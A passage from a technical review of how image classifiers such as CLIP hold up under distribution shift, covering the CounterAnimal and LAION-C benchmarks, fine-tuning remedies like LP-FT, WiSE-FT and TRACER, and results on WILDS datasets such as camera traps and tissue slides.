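Another approach is to look for situations that are rare even on the web. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* with CounterAnimal, a set of about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the nature website iNaturalist. They labelled the background of each photograph and tested a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model was most and least accurate, if the two accuracies differed by more than 5 percentage points. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. It recognised 87.8% of vultures in the sky and 41.8% in trees.

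The whole set then allowed them to compare CLIP models that differ in size and training data.

| CLIP model | Training pictures | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| Base (ViT-B/16) | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| Largest (ViT-bigG/14) | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
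| Base (ViT-B/16) | DFN, 2 billion, strictly filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| Large (ViT-L/14) | DataComp, 1 billion, strictly filtered | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |

Training the base model on five times as much data from the same source reduced its accuracy loss by less than a point. Larger models and better-filtered data helped much more. Wang and colleagues suggest that a larger web collection contains the same patterns as a smaller one, such as polar bears appearing on snow, so models still learn them.

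Some of the benefit of size is higher accuracy in general. If all the models followed a probit line with slope 1 through the base model trained on 2 billion LAION pictures, the largest model would lose 14.5 points, compared with 20.0 for the base model. It actually lost 10.6, so general accuracy could account for more than half of the improvement. The remaining 4 points or so suggest that size helps a little with unusual backgrounds, or that the true line is steeper.

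Wang and colleagues also found that ImageNet-trained models lost less accuracy than CLIP models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. This is poor evidence that ImageNet models have fewer weaknesses of this kind, because the study used backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly. That puts CLIP models at the same kind of disadvantage that ImageNet models have on ImageNet-A. Wang and colleagues chose the backgrounds this way deliberately, to find CLIP's own weaknesses. The test is good evidence that CLIP models have such weaknesses, since those with other designs and training data also lost accuracy.

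Later work questions whether the background causes the loss of accuracy. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested the CLIP models with a method that separates the animal from its background. For two of the strongest models, the losses were about 10% and 6% whether or not the method was used. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) finds other causes, including viewpoint, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. This is plausible, since a vulture has its wings spread in the sky but usually not in a tree. The loss of accuracy still stands, but these results weaken the claim that a spurious link to the background causes it.

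CLIP relies on some misleading clues. *From What to How* (2025) examined the features behind CLIP's confident predictions and found over 220 failure cases, including some involving spurious visual correlations, ambiguous class names and text inside the picture. Larger CLIP models did better.

### Distortions designed to be absent from the web

Photographs of any natural situation may be somewhere on the web, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C* from synthetically distorted pictures of kinds that hardly anyone would upload. For example, they rebuilt ImageNet pictures as mosaics of smaller pictures, cut them into bent vertical lines, or covered them with stickers or geometric shapes. They used six distortions at five strengths to produce more than 130,000 pictures in 16 broad categories such as dog, boat and chair.

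The older benchmark, ImageNet-C, uses blur, noise and similar defects, and Li and colleagues easily found such pictures in LAION. To check that the distortions in their own benchmark, LAION-C, were less familiar, they used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's features for two sets of pictures. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower scores on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence, since a distortion can lower scores by destroying information, even if it is not new.

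Li and colleagues tested 58 models and compared them with 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds before choosing a category. Accuracy varied widely between models, but the best ones matched or beat the best human observers. Unless the distortions are more common on the web than they appear, this is evidence that large pretrained models don't succeed only because their training data covered the test conditions. It doesn't show that these models are better than people at recognition in general, because the test deliberately included pictures that are hard for people, and 2.5 seconds is little time to make sense of a mosaic.

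Because LAION-C is synthetic, its results are also a weak guide to natural shifts. Synthetic tests may be more useful for finding pictures that a given model is likely to get wrong. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ranked pictures by the probability a classifier gave the right class after artificial corruption. Across 44 classifiers, the fifth of pictures with the lowest probabilities contained on average 67% of the failures on mildly degraded copies, made by photographing the pictures on a screen. Ranking by the classifier's ordinary confidence found 58%.

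### When coverage is enough

For someone who has to sort sketches, it may not matter that a model had already seen sketches in training, since that training helps it classify more of them correctly. In the 2024 experiment, adding renditions to the training data more than doubled accuracy on renditions while barely lowering accuracy on photographs. Zhang and colleagues remark that pretraining on more data "blurs the notion of 'OOD' itself", and users often benefit when fewer of their images are out of distribution.

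This reply is right as long as the training data cover the kind of data the model will be used on. Otherwise, it matters why the model scored well. Suppose the park replaces its cameras with thermal ones, and the pretraining data contain almost no thermal pictures of animals. If a model scored high on ImageNet-Sketch because it can handle new styles, the park could expect some of that ability to carry over. But if the high score came from millions of sketches in the training data, it is very weak evidence about performance on thermal pictures. The CLIP model trained only on natural pictures, which did poorly on renditions, is then a better precedent.

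If the training data are public, the park can search them for thermal pictures before relying on the model. If it finds few, it can label some of its own thermal pictures to measure the model's accuracy directly, and it may not need to label many more to improve that accuracy. In the 2024 experiment, models that had trained on more natural pictures needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

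## Whether the advantage survives fine-tuning

People usually fine-tune a pretrained network before deploying it, because this raises accuracy on their task. But fine-tuning also makes the network more like one trained only on the task's data, which can make it less robust. CLIP lost much of its robustness advantage when Radford and colleagues trained a classifier on its features with ImageNet labels. If this always happened, broad pretraining would make zero-shot models more robust but would give fine-tuned models little beyond higher overall accuracy.

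### How effective robustness changes during training

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) gave the first systematic account in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. Most of their networks were Big Transfer models, ordinary image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, on a larger version of ImageNet or on JFT, Google's internal image collection. They fine-tuned these networks on ImageNet or CIFAR-10 and measured effective robustness after every pass through the training data.

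In the pretrained networks, effective robustness rose to a peak partway through fine-tuning and then declined. By the end it had vanished on ImageNetV2, but the same network kept some of it on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. Networks trained from random initial weights never showed significant effective robustness. Larger networks and larger, more varied pretraining sets gave higher peaks.

As effective robustness declined, ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising, but OOD accuracy rose more slowly than the line predicts. For example, a network with 70% ID and 60% OOD accuracy is 5 points above the invented line from earlier, which has slope 1 and intercept −0.4. If further training raises those accuracies to 84% and 72.4%, the network is exactly on the line, but its OOD accuracy is about 12 points higher. Stopping when effective robustness peaked would preserve the 5-point advantage but forgo that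 gain.

Fine-tuning also changed which images the networks got wrong. All the standard networks in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images. A JFT-pretrained network, at the peak of its advantage, classified about a tenth of these correctly, and the 237 images had no obvious pattern. It was also right unusually often where more accurate networks were wrong, which violates one of the two conditions in Mania and Sra's explanation of the line. By the end of fine-tuning, its mistakes resembled those of standard networks.

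Andreassen and colleagues tested whether networks lose effective robustness during fine-tuning because they forget what they learned in pretraining. When they fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness. Reusing the pretraining classes and changing the difficulty of the training examples over time didn't help either.

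### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several CLIP models on ImageNet in *TRACER*. The table shows one of them, the base-sized ViT-B/16, before and after LP-FT, which trains the final layer first and then the whole network. The gaps are calculated from the unrounded scores.

| Test set | Zero-shot | After LP-FT | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
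| ImageNet | 68.3% | 82.4% | – | – |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.9% | 72.7% | 6.4 | 9.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7% | 72.8% | −9.4 | 9.6 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3% | 50.3% | 20.1 | 32.1 |
| ObjectNet | 54.2% | 54.4% | 14.2 | 28.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0% | 49.3% | 18.4 | 33.2 |

Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 14 points and widened the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on each shifted test set. ImageNetV2 accuracy rose by almost 11 points, so that gap grew only because ImageNet accuracy rose more. On ObjectNet, accuracy stayed about the same and the gap doubled. Accuracy clearly fell only on ImageNet-R, by 4.9 points.

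Baek and colleagues' line for ImageNetV2 predicts 55.7% for the zero-shot model and 71.7% for the fine-tuned one. Effective robustness therefore fell from 6.3 points to 1.1. After plain fine-tuning, which trains the whole network at once, it was 0.4 points.

Part of this decline may come from using ImageNet as the reference. Shi and colleagues showed that this overstates the advantage of zero-shot CLIP models. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removes the overstatement, so the measured advantage shrinks even if the model handles all other pictures as well as before. The unchanged ObjectNet score fits this explanation, but the lower ImageNet-R score does not, because there the model lost accuracy on the shifted pictures themselves.

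### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a mechanism for such losses. Fine-tuning often starts with a random final layer, so the early updates change the network's features while that layer is still wrong. The features change mainly for inputs like the fine-tuning data. The final layer then adapts to the changed features, so it fits poorly on other inputs, whose features changed less.

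A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. Each input is a pair of numbers (*a*, *b*), and the right answer is 2*a* + 2*b*. The pretrained network computes the feature *a* + *b*, and the final layer multiplies it by a weight *v*, so the ideal *v* is 2. The value of *b* is zero in all the training examples.

- **Training only the final layer** gives *v* = 2, which is right for every input, including those where *b* is not zero.
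- **Training everything from *v* = 0** changes *v* and the feature's dependence on *a* together. The dependence on *b* gets no updates, because *b* is always zero. With very small steps, training ends at *v* = 1.25 and the feature 1.60*a* + *b*. All training examples are right, since 1.25 × 1.60 = 2, but the input (0, 1) gets 1.25 instead of 2.
- **Training the final layer first and then everything** starts the second stage at *v* = 2. The training error is already zero, so the features do not change.

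Stopping the second procedure early would not help, because *v* only rises from 0 to 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. With perfect pretrained features, training only the final layer gives no error on shifted data, while full fine-tuning from a random final layer has some error throughout training.

They then compared full fine-tuning, linear probing (training only the final layer) and LP-FT on ten shifts.

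| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning beat linear probing on only two of the ten shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, whose new images closely match the originals. It also did better when the pretrained features were poor. Even when the researchers used out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

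They also measured how far fine-tuning moved the features of a set of animal pictures. The features of familiar pictures moved about 13% further than those of shifted ones, which agrees with the theory, but the difference is small. LP-FT moved both less than a fifteenth as far as full fine-tuning did, which is a stronger result.

### Averaging the weights

Another remedy leaves the training alone and changes the network afterwards. WiSE-FT, by Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, has two steps:

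1. Fine-tune the zero-shot model in the usual way and keep a copy of the original.
2. Replace every weight with a mixture of its old and new values:

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ₁,

where θ₀ stands for the zero-shot model's weights, θ₁ for the fine-tuned model's weights, and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a weight that fine-tuning changed from 0.2 to 0.6 becomes 0.4. The result is a single network, which takes no longer to run than the original.

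Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models works because the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot one, and accuracy stays high all along the straight path between their weights. Averaging two networks that started from different random values usually produces a useless network. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) suggests that averaging may help less when a different fine-tuning method moves the weights out of the region where accuracy stays high.

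Wortsman and colleagues report the following scores for a large CLIP model, ViT-L/14, with high-resolution pictures.

| Model | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 60.9% | 69.1% | 77.7% |
| Final layer fine-tuned | 85.2% | 75.8% | 85.3% | 58.7% | 67.2% | 76.1% |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | 79.8% | 57.9% | 63.3% | 65.4% |
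| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 79.5% | 89.4% | 64.7% | 71.1% | 79.9% |

WiSE-FT beat the zero-shot model on all five variants, though by only 0.4 points on ImageNet-R. It also beat ordinary fine-tuning, by 0.6 points on ImageNet and by an average of 8.3 points on the shifted tests.

The middle rows show that feature distortion cannot fully explain the loss. Training only the final layer leaves the features unchanged, yet accuracy fell on four variants. The fully fine-tuned model lost far more accuracy, even though it started with a good final layer built from the class names. A good starting layer therefore doesn't prevent the loss, although a poor one can increase it.

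Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model is more confident on shifted images. When the two models differ only in the final layer, averaging their weights is the same as averaging their outputs, so the result tends to match the more confident model when their predictions differ. It is less clear why averaging works so well across a whole network.

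Averaging also makes the choice of training settings less risky. In one comparison on ViT-B/16, two learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. Someone choosing by ImageNet accuracy could easily pick the worse one for new data. Averaging removed the trade-off between ImageNet accuracy and robustness even at the learning rate that had damaged robustness.

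### Holding the model near its starting point

Regularization during fine-tuning can limit the damage. The simplest version, L2-SP, penalizes moving the weights away from their pretrained values. Self-distillation instead penalizes differences between the network's outputs or features and those of a teacher, which is another copy of the network. If the teacher is the unchanged pretrained model, the penalty also makes it harder to learn the new task. If the teacher is a running average of recent weights, it becomes so similar to the network that the penalty stops having much effect.

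TRACER uses a teacher between these extremes. Its weights are an average over all of training so far, including the pretrained starting point, with the most emphasis on the beginning and end of training. The network minimises

CLIP's matching loss + λ × difference from the teacher,

where λ sets the strength of the pull.

Asadollahzadeh and colleagues analyze self-distillation from a fixed teacher in a simplified linear model. In the directions covered by the training data, the final weights are an average of the pretrained weights, weighted by λ/(1 + λ), and the new solution, weighted by 1/(1 + λ). In all other directions, they do not change. WiSE-FT, which averages the pretrained weights with those from ordinary fine-tuning, gives the same result in this model when α = 1/(1 + λ). The two methods are therefore more closely related than they appear, although they can behave differently in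 real networks, which are not linear.

The next table compares the remedies on ViT-B/16. It omits WiSE-FT but includes Model Stock, which also averages the weights of pretrained and fine-tuned models. CaRot uses a running-average teacher.

| Method | ImageNet | V2 | R | A | Sketch | Average of the four variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3% | 61.9% | 77.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 59.5% |
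| Plain fine-tuning | 82.8% | 72.6% | 68.5% | 39.2% | 48.0% | 57.1% |
| L2-SP | 82.9% | 72.6% | 68.8% | 39.7% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| LP-FT | 82.1% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 46.3% | 48.7% | 59.4% |
| Unchanging teacher | 82.1% | 73.1% | 72.9% | 42.3% | 49.9% | 59.6% |
| Model Stock | 84.1% | 74.8% | 71.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% | 62.4% |
| CaRot | 83.2% | 74.1% | 77.7% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 64.0% |
| TRACER | 82.8% | 74.1% | 79.3% | 54.7% | 53.7% | 65.5% |

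TRACER gained 8.4 points over plain fine-tuning on the shifted tests and lost less than 0.1 points on ImageNet. Model Stock scored 1.3 points higher than TRACER on ImageNet, so it is the better choice of the two if only accuracy on familiar pictures matters. LP-FT gained 2.3 points on the shifted tests and lost 0.7 on ImageNet. Penalising changes to the weights made almost no difference.

Small leads in this table mean little, because the LP-FT scores differ from those in the first CLIP table, with a 3-point gap on ImageNet-A. Both sets of scores come from the same paper and are averages over three runs. Scores varied by only about 0.3 points between runs, so something else must have differed between the two sets.

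Strengthening the pull, which λ controls, lowers ID accuracy. In a separate series of runs that included ObjectNet, raising λ from 0.1 to 1 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 83.3% to 82.7% and raised average OOD accuracy from 61.9% to 64.1%. Raising λ further to 10 lowered both, to 80.5% and 63.3%. TRACER took about 38% longer to train than plain fine-tuning.

### Whether the remedies beat the zero-shot model everywhere

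TRACER was more accurate than the zero-shot model on all five variants, with both ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14. On ObjectNet, the ViT-B/16 version scored 58.3% against 54.2%. But TRACER did not keep all of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. On ImageNetV2, it is about 2.1 points above Baek and colleagues' line, compared with 6.3 for the zero-shot model it started from. For the large model in the WiSE-FT experiment, the figure fell from 5.8 to 2.2. The fine-tuned models are much better on the new pictures, but their higher ImageNet accuracy would predict most of that improvement.

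With an older CLIP design, ResNet-50, TRACER traded one variant against another.

| Test set | Zero-shot | TRACER |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 59.8% | 76.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 52.9% | 65.6% |
| ObjectNet | 40.3% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.5% | 34.3% |
| ImageNet-A | 23.3% | 19.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 60.7% | 51.5% |
| Average of the five variants | 42.5% | 42.7% |

The average rose slightly, but only because a large gain on ImageNetV2 more than offset a 9-point loss on art and other renditions. LP-FT averaged 41.6% on this network, slightly below plain fine-tuning at 42.0%, although it helped on the other two networks.

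Several of the other comparisons used only one network design. Asadollahzadeh and colleagues compared TRACER with Model Stock, L2-SP and the unchanging teacher only on ViT-B/16. Kumar and colleagues also used only that network for their ImageNet tests, and ran each setting once. The evidence for WiSE-FT is broader, because the method also improved accuracy under shift for other zero-shot models. On BASIC-L, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by over 7 points on average under shift and by 0.4 points on ImageNet. But WiSE-FT needs a model that can already do the task zero-shot, so it does not apply to a pretrained network with no suitable final layer.

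These methods may depend on the network's design because of what they hold constant. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, also found that existing regularization methods did not reliably preserve robustness across CLIP designs. They argue that keeping weights or features similar on the training pictures is a poor substitute for keeping predictions similar on shifted ones. Since they had no shifted pictures to train on, they altered the training pictures at random and penalised the network when its outputs on them moved away from the pretrained model's. They report better OOD performance than the pretrained model on all four CLIP networks they tried, including ResNet-50. Because the alterations are synthetic, the method may protect the model less well against natural shifts that do not resemble them.

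## Losses in hospitals, satellite images and camera traps

Nearly all the evidence on broad pretraining so far comes from web pictures of everyday objects. Hospitals and wildlife agencies use different pictures, which have specialised labels and come from equipment that varies from site to site. CLIP's training data probably contain far more sketches than images of stained lymph node tissue, so its advantage on ImageNet-Sketch may not carry over to such medical images.

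### What changes in the WILDS datasets

WILDS, a collection of ten datasets released in 2021, is a common test for models used in these settings. Koh and colleagues chose the data and metrics with specialists in each field. Every example has a record of its source, such as the camera that took the photo.

| Dataset | Task | What differs in the test data |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph (182 species) | Cameras |
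| Camelyon17 | Tell whether a patch of lymph node contains a tumour | Hospital |
| RxRx1 | Tell which of 1,139 genetic treatments some cells received | Laboratory batch |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict the results of 128 laboratory tests on a molecule | Basic structure of the molecule |
| GlobalWheat | Find the heads of wheat plants in a photograph | Countries |
| CivilComments | Tell whether an online comment is toxic | Social group the comment mentions |
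| FMoW | Name the building or land use in a satellite image (62 types) | Years, scored on the worst region |
| PovertyMap | Estimate a local wealth index from a satellite image | Countries, scored on town or country |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating from the text of a review | Reviewers |
| Py150 | Predict the next piece of a Python program | Software projects |

In most of these datasets, the test examples come from sources absent from the training data. In CivilComments, however, every social group appears in training, and the score is for the group on which the model does worst.

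The training data usually cover many sources, such as more than 200 cameras or 33 batches of cell images, so a network has a chance to learn which features stay the same across sources. Camelyon17's 455,954 patches, however, come from only five hospitals.

Even a small change in the cell images can matter. Biologists try to keep temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations constant between batches, but the images still differ in ways unrelated to the treatment.

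### How much the baseline networks lost

Koh and colleagues trained standard networks of the time on each dataset. The type of ID score differs between datasets, and the choice matters as much here as for the wheat photographs.

| Dataset | Score | ID comparison | ID | OOD | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Old sources | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Old sources | 93.2 | 70.3 | 22.9 |
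| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed training | 39.8 | 29.9 | 9.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 | 7.2 |
| GlobalWheat | Accuracy | Mixed training | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy | Average | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | Mixed training | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of town and country | Mixed training | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
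| Amazon | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Average | 71.9 | 53.8 | 18.1 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on method and class names | Old sources | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

"Old sources" is the train-to-train comparison, and "mixed training" is the mixed-to-test comparison, in which a second network trained on some of the new data. For the molecules, Koh and colleagues shuffled all the data and split them at random. For the comments and reviews, the ID score is the average over everyone, so the gap measures unequal accuracy across groups or reviewers as well as any effect of new data.

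The mixed-training rows give the clearest evidence that the shift itself reduces accuracy. On the cell images, a network trained without images from the new batches was three quarters as accurate as one trained with some of them.

Macro F1, the score for camera traps, treats all species equally. For each species, precision is the share of photographs given its name that really show it, and recall is the share of its photographs that the network finds. The two combine as

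F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and macro F1 is the plain average over species. A species with 60% precision and 40% recall has an F1 of 48%, and it counts as much as one with a thousand times as many photographs. Koh and colleagues chose this score because rare and endangered animals are the most important ones to monitor.

The tissue score needs a different adjustment because half of the patches contain tumour, and guessing therefore gives 50%. The network was 43.2 points better than guessing at the old hospitals and 20.3 points better at the new one, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Its score at the new hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. Two runs that differ only in their random numbers would typically score about 7 points apart.

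One shift can also worsen the effect of another. On the satellite images, Koh and colleagues found regional differences in accuracy only when they tested on images from later years. On those images, one network was right for 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

Three training methods designed for such shifts did little to help. CORAL penalises differences between the network's features for different sources, IRM penalises features that would need a different final layer for each source, and Group DRO gives the most weight to the source with the highest loss. On tissue slides, all three scored between 59.5% and 68.4%, below ordinary training. On camera traps, CORAL scored 1.8 points above ordinary training and IRM scored 15.9 points below it.

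The exception was CivilComments, where Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%. The groups with low accuracy in CivilComments are already in the training data, so a training method can give them more weight, which is impossible for a hospital whose slides are not in the training data.

### Real shifts that cost little

A large drop in performance was one of the criteria for including a dataset in WILDS. The ten gaps therefore show how much performance a model can lose under a real shift, but their average is not an estimate of the typical loss.

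Koh and colleagues also describe shifts that they examined but left out. Networks applied to Amazon reviews lost only a modest amount of accuracy under many changes of product category or year, as did networks applied to Yelp reviews under many changes of user or year. They also list object recognition for self-driving cars in new locations among the shifts without a performance drop.

In other cases performance differed greatly, but the shift was not the cause. One dataset records pedestrians whom New York police stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and the task is to predict whether they had one. Accuracy varied widely between racial groups and between locations, and the differences did not shrink when Koh and colleagues trained models specifically on the groups and places with the worst results. A lack of training data cannot be the reason, because Black and Hispanic pedestrians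 had the worst results despite making up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues suspect that biased policing made the records for these groups noisier. They oppose the policy behind these stops and any software meant to improve it, and used the data only to study the properties of such records.

A third kind of case was too unclear to use. Models that predict where proteins bind to DNA generally did worse on new cell types. But no model could handle all the cell types at once, even when trained on all of them, and some types were much harder than others. The measured gap therefore reflected both the shift and differences in difficulty between cell types.

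The evidence from medicine is also mixed. Koh and colleagues cite one study in which a hospital's change of electronic records system lowered a model's performance, and several that found only small performance differences between demographic groups. They point out that medical shifts often change what a label means, for example when doctors revise a procedure or a definition. Pretraining on more varied images would not help a network handle such changes.

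### Tissue slides from an unseen hospital

Before a pathologist looks at a slice of tissue, a technician stains it with two dyes. Haematoxylin colours cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin colours most of the rest pink. The strength of each colour depends on the laboratory's recipe, and the scanner that digitises the slide affects colour and sharpness. Patients also differ between hospitals, but earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues suggests that staining is the main source of variation.

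A network can easily come to rely on these colours. If tumours at the training hospitals usually look dark purple, a network may learn to associate dark purple with tumours, and will then raise false alarms on slides from a laboratory that uses more haematoxylin. One remedy, stain colour jitter, randomly changes the strength of the two dyes in the training pictures without changing the cells' shapes. It requires knowledge of staining and does not help with camera traps.

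Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *D-GAP*, look for a remedy that works on any kind of picture. They start with the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, or strength, and a phase, or position. The phases carry most of the outlines, while the amplitudes carry much of the colour and texture. D-GAP takes a labelled training picture and an unlabelled picture from the new source, keeps the phases of the training picture, and mixes the amplitudes:

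new amplitude = (1 − *D*) × training amplitude + *D* × new-source amplitude.

If a wave has amplitude 10 in the training picture and 20 in the other, and *D* is 0.3, the mixed amplitude is 13. *D* is larger for waves where a small change in amplitude would change the network's training loss more, on the theory that the network depends too heavily on those waves. Because the mixing can blur the picture, D-GAP then blends in some of the original pixels from both pictures.

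Wang and colleagues tested this on two WILDS datasets and two others, BirdCalls (recordings of birds from different habitats and microphones) and Galaxy10 (pictures of galaxies from different telescopes). The comparison network in the table started from the same pretrained weights and was trained with LP-FT, which trains the final layer before the rest.

| Dataset | LP-FT: ID | OOD | Gap | D-GAP: ID | OOD | Gap |
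|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (F1) | 46.4 | 31.2 | 15.2 | 51.9 | 36.8 | 15.1 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 92.3 | 91.4 | 0.9 | 98.6 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| BirdCalls (F1) | 73.1 | 30.1 | 43.0 | 75.4 | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| Galaxy10 (accuracy) | 93.6 | 54.3 | 39.3 | 95.3 | 83.4 | 11.9 |

On galaxy images, D-GAP gained 29 points on the new telescope, much more than a general improvement would bring, and less than 2 on the old one. Telescopes differ in resolution and colour, and mixing amplitudes can imitate those differences. On camera traps, both scores rose by about the same amount, so the gap stayed about the same.

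The most surprising figure is for tissue without D-GAP. The LP-FT network and the WILDS baseline had similar ID accuracy (92.3% and 93.2%), but at the new hospital the LP-FT network scored 91.4% and the baseline 70.3%. General accuracy cannot explain this 21-point difference. The pretrained starting weights or the two-stage fine-tuning may explain it, but the comparison does not separate their effects. Pretraining on ordinary photographs is unlikely to be enough, since Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the wide scatter in accuracy at the new hospital.

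That scatter also makes the result less certain than it looks, because a training method that does very well at this hospital may not be reliable at the next. When Wang and colleagues blended only the pixels of the two pictures, accuracy at the new hospital fell to 69.8%.

Pretraining on tissue images seems to help more reliably. Networks pretrained on large collections of slides handle altered and unfamiliar slides better than older image networks do, but they still lose accuracy when the test slides are less like the training slides. The largest are often no more robust than mid-sized ones.

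### New cameras for the same animals

CLIP is almost useless on iWildCam without fine-tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ViT-B/16 model has a macro F1 of only 8.7 on the old cameras and 11.0 on the new ones. The shift causes no loss, but only because the score on the old cameras is already so low.

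Fine-tuned CLIP can be compared with the networks in WILDS and D-GAP. Yuan and colleagues tested three CLIP designs. Their method keeps the network's outputs on altered pictures close to those of the pretrained model.

| Network and method | Reported by | ID F1 | OOD F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WILDS baseline | Koh and colleagues | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| ResNet-50, LP-FT | Wang and colleagues | 46.4 | 31.2 | 15.2 |
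| ResNet-50, D-GAP | Wang and colleagues | 51.9 | 36.8 | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, plain fine-tuning | Morelli and colleagues | 47.2 | 35.6 | 11.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, SAE-FT | Morelli and colleagues | 49.6 | 38.1 | 11.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, method of Yuan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | 51.7 | 39.3 | 12.4 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, method of Yuan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | 41.7 | 32.4 | 9.3 |
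| CLIP ResNet-50, method of Yuan and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | 45.9 | 29.1 | 16.9 |

From the WILDS baseline to the best CLIP model, the ID score rose by 4.7 points and the OOD score by 8.3, so the gap narrowed. Higher ID accuracy doesn't fully explain the narrowing, because the plainly fine-tuned ViT-B/16 has almost the same ID score as the WILDS baseline but scores 4.6 points higher on the new cameras. This comparison shows the extra robustness without a fitted line. The baseline's OOD score has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between runs, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although the two networks also differ in design and training settings.

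CLIP's pretraining data cannot be the whole reason, because the CLIP ResNet-50 learned from the same web pictures and did no better on the new cameras than the WILDS baseline. The difference between CLIP's ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is even clearer in plain accuracy. With the same fine-tuning method, both scored 81.1% on the old cameras, but on the new ones ResNet-50 scored 69.4% and ViT-B/16 78.3%. The network's design evidently affects how much of the benefit of broad data remains after fine-tuning.

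The size of the loss also depends heavily on the score used. The ViT-B/16 lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on the new cameras but 12.4 points of macro F1. Common animals dominate the accuracy figure, so most of the loss must be on species with few photographs. A park that uses the model to monitor a rare cat could therefore be badly misled, even if its counts of a common antelope stayed about as accurate as before.

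Differences of a few points between methods are not very reliable, because the studies report different scores for the same methods. Morelli and colleagues report F1 scores of 47.2 and 35.6 for plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, while Yuan and colleagues report 32.8 and 22.3. Almost any method looks like a large improvement over a baseline as weak as Yuan and colleagues'. Their table also contains at least one impossible entry, an average F1 of 59.8 beside an average recall of 30.5. Even with perfect precision, that recall would allow an F1 of at most 46.7.

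### When staying close to the pretrained model hurts

On ImageNet, the fine-tuning methods that best preserved robustness kept the network close to the pretrained CLIP model. Field data are a harder test of this approach because pretraining provides much less information about the task.

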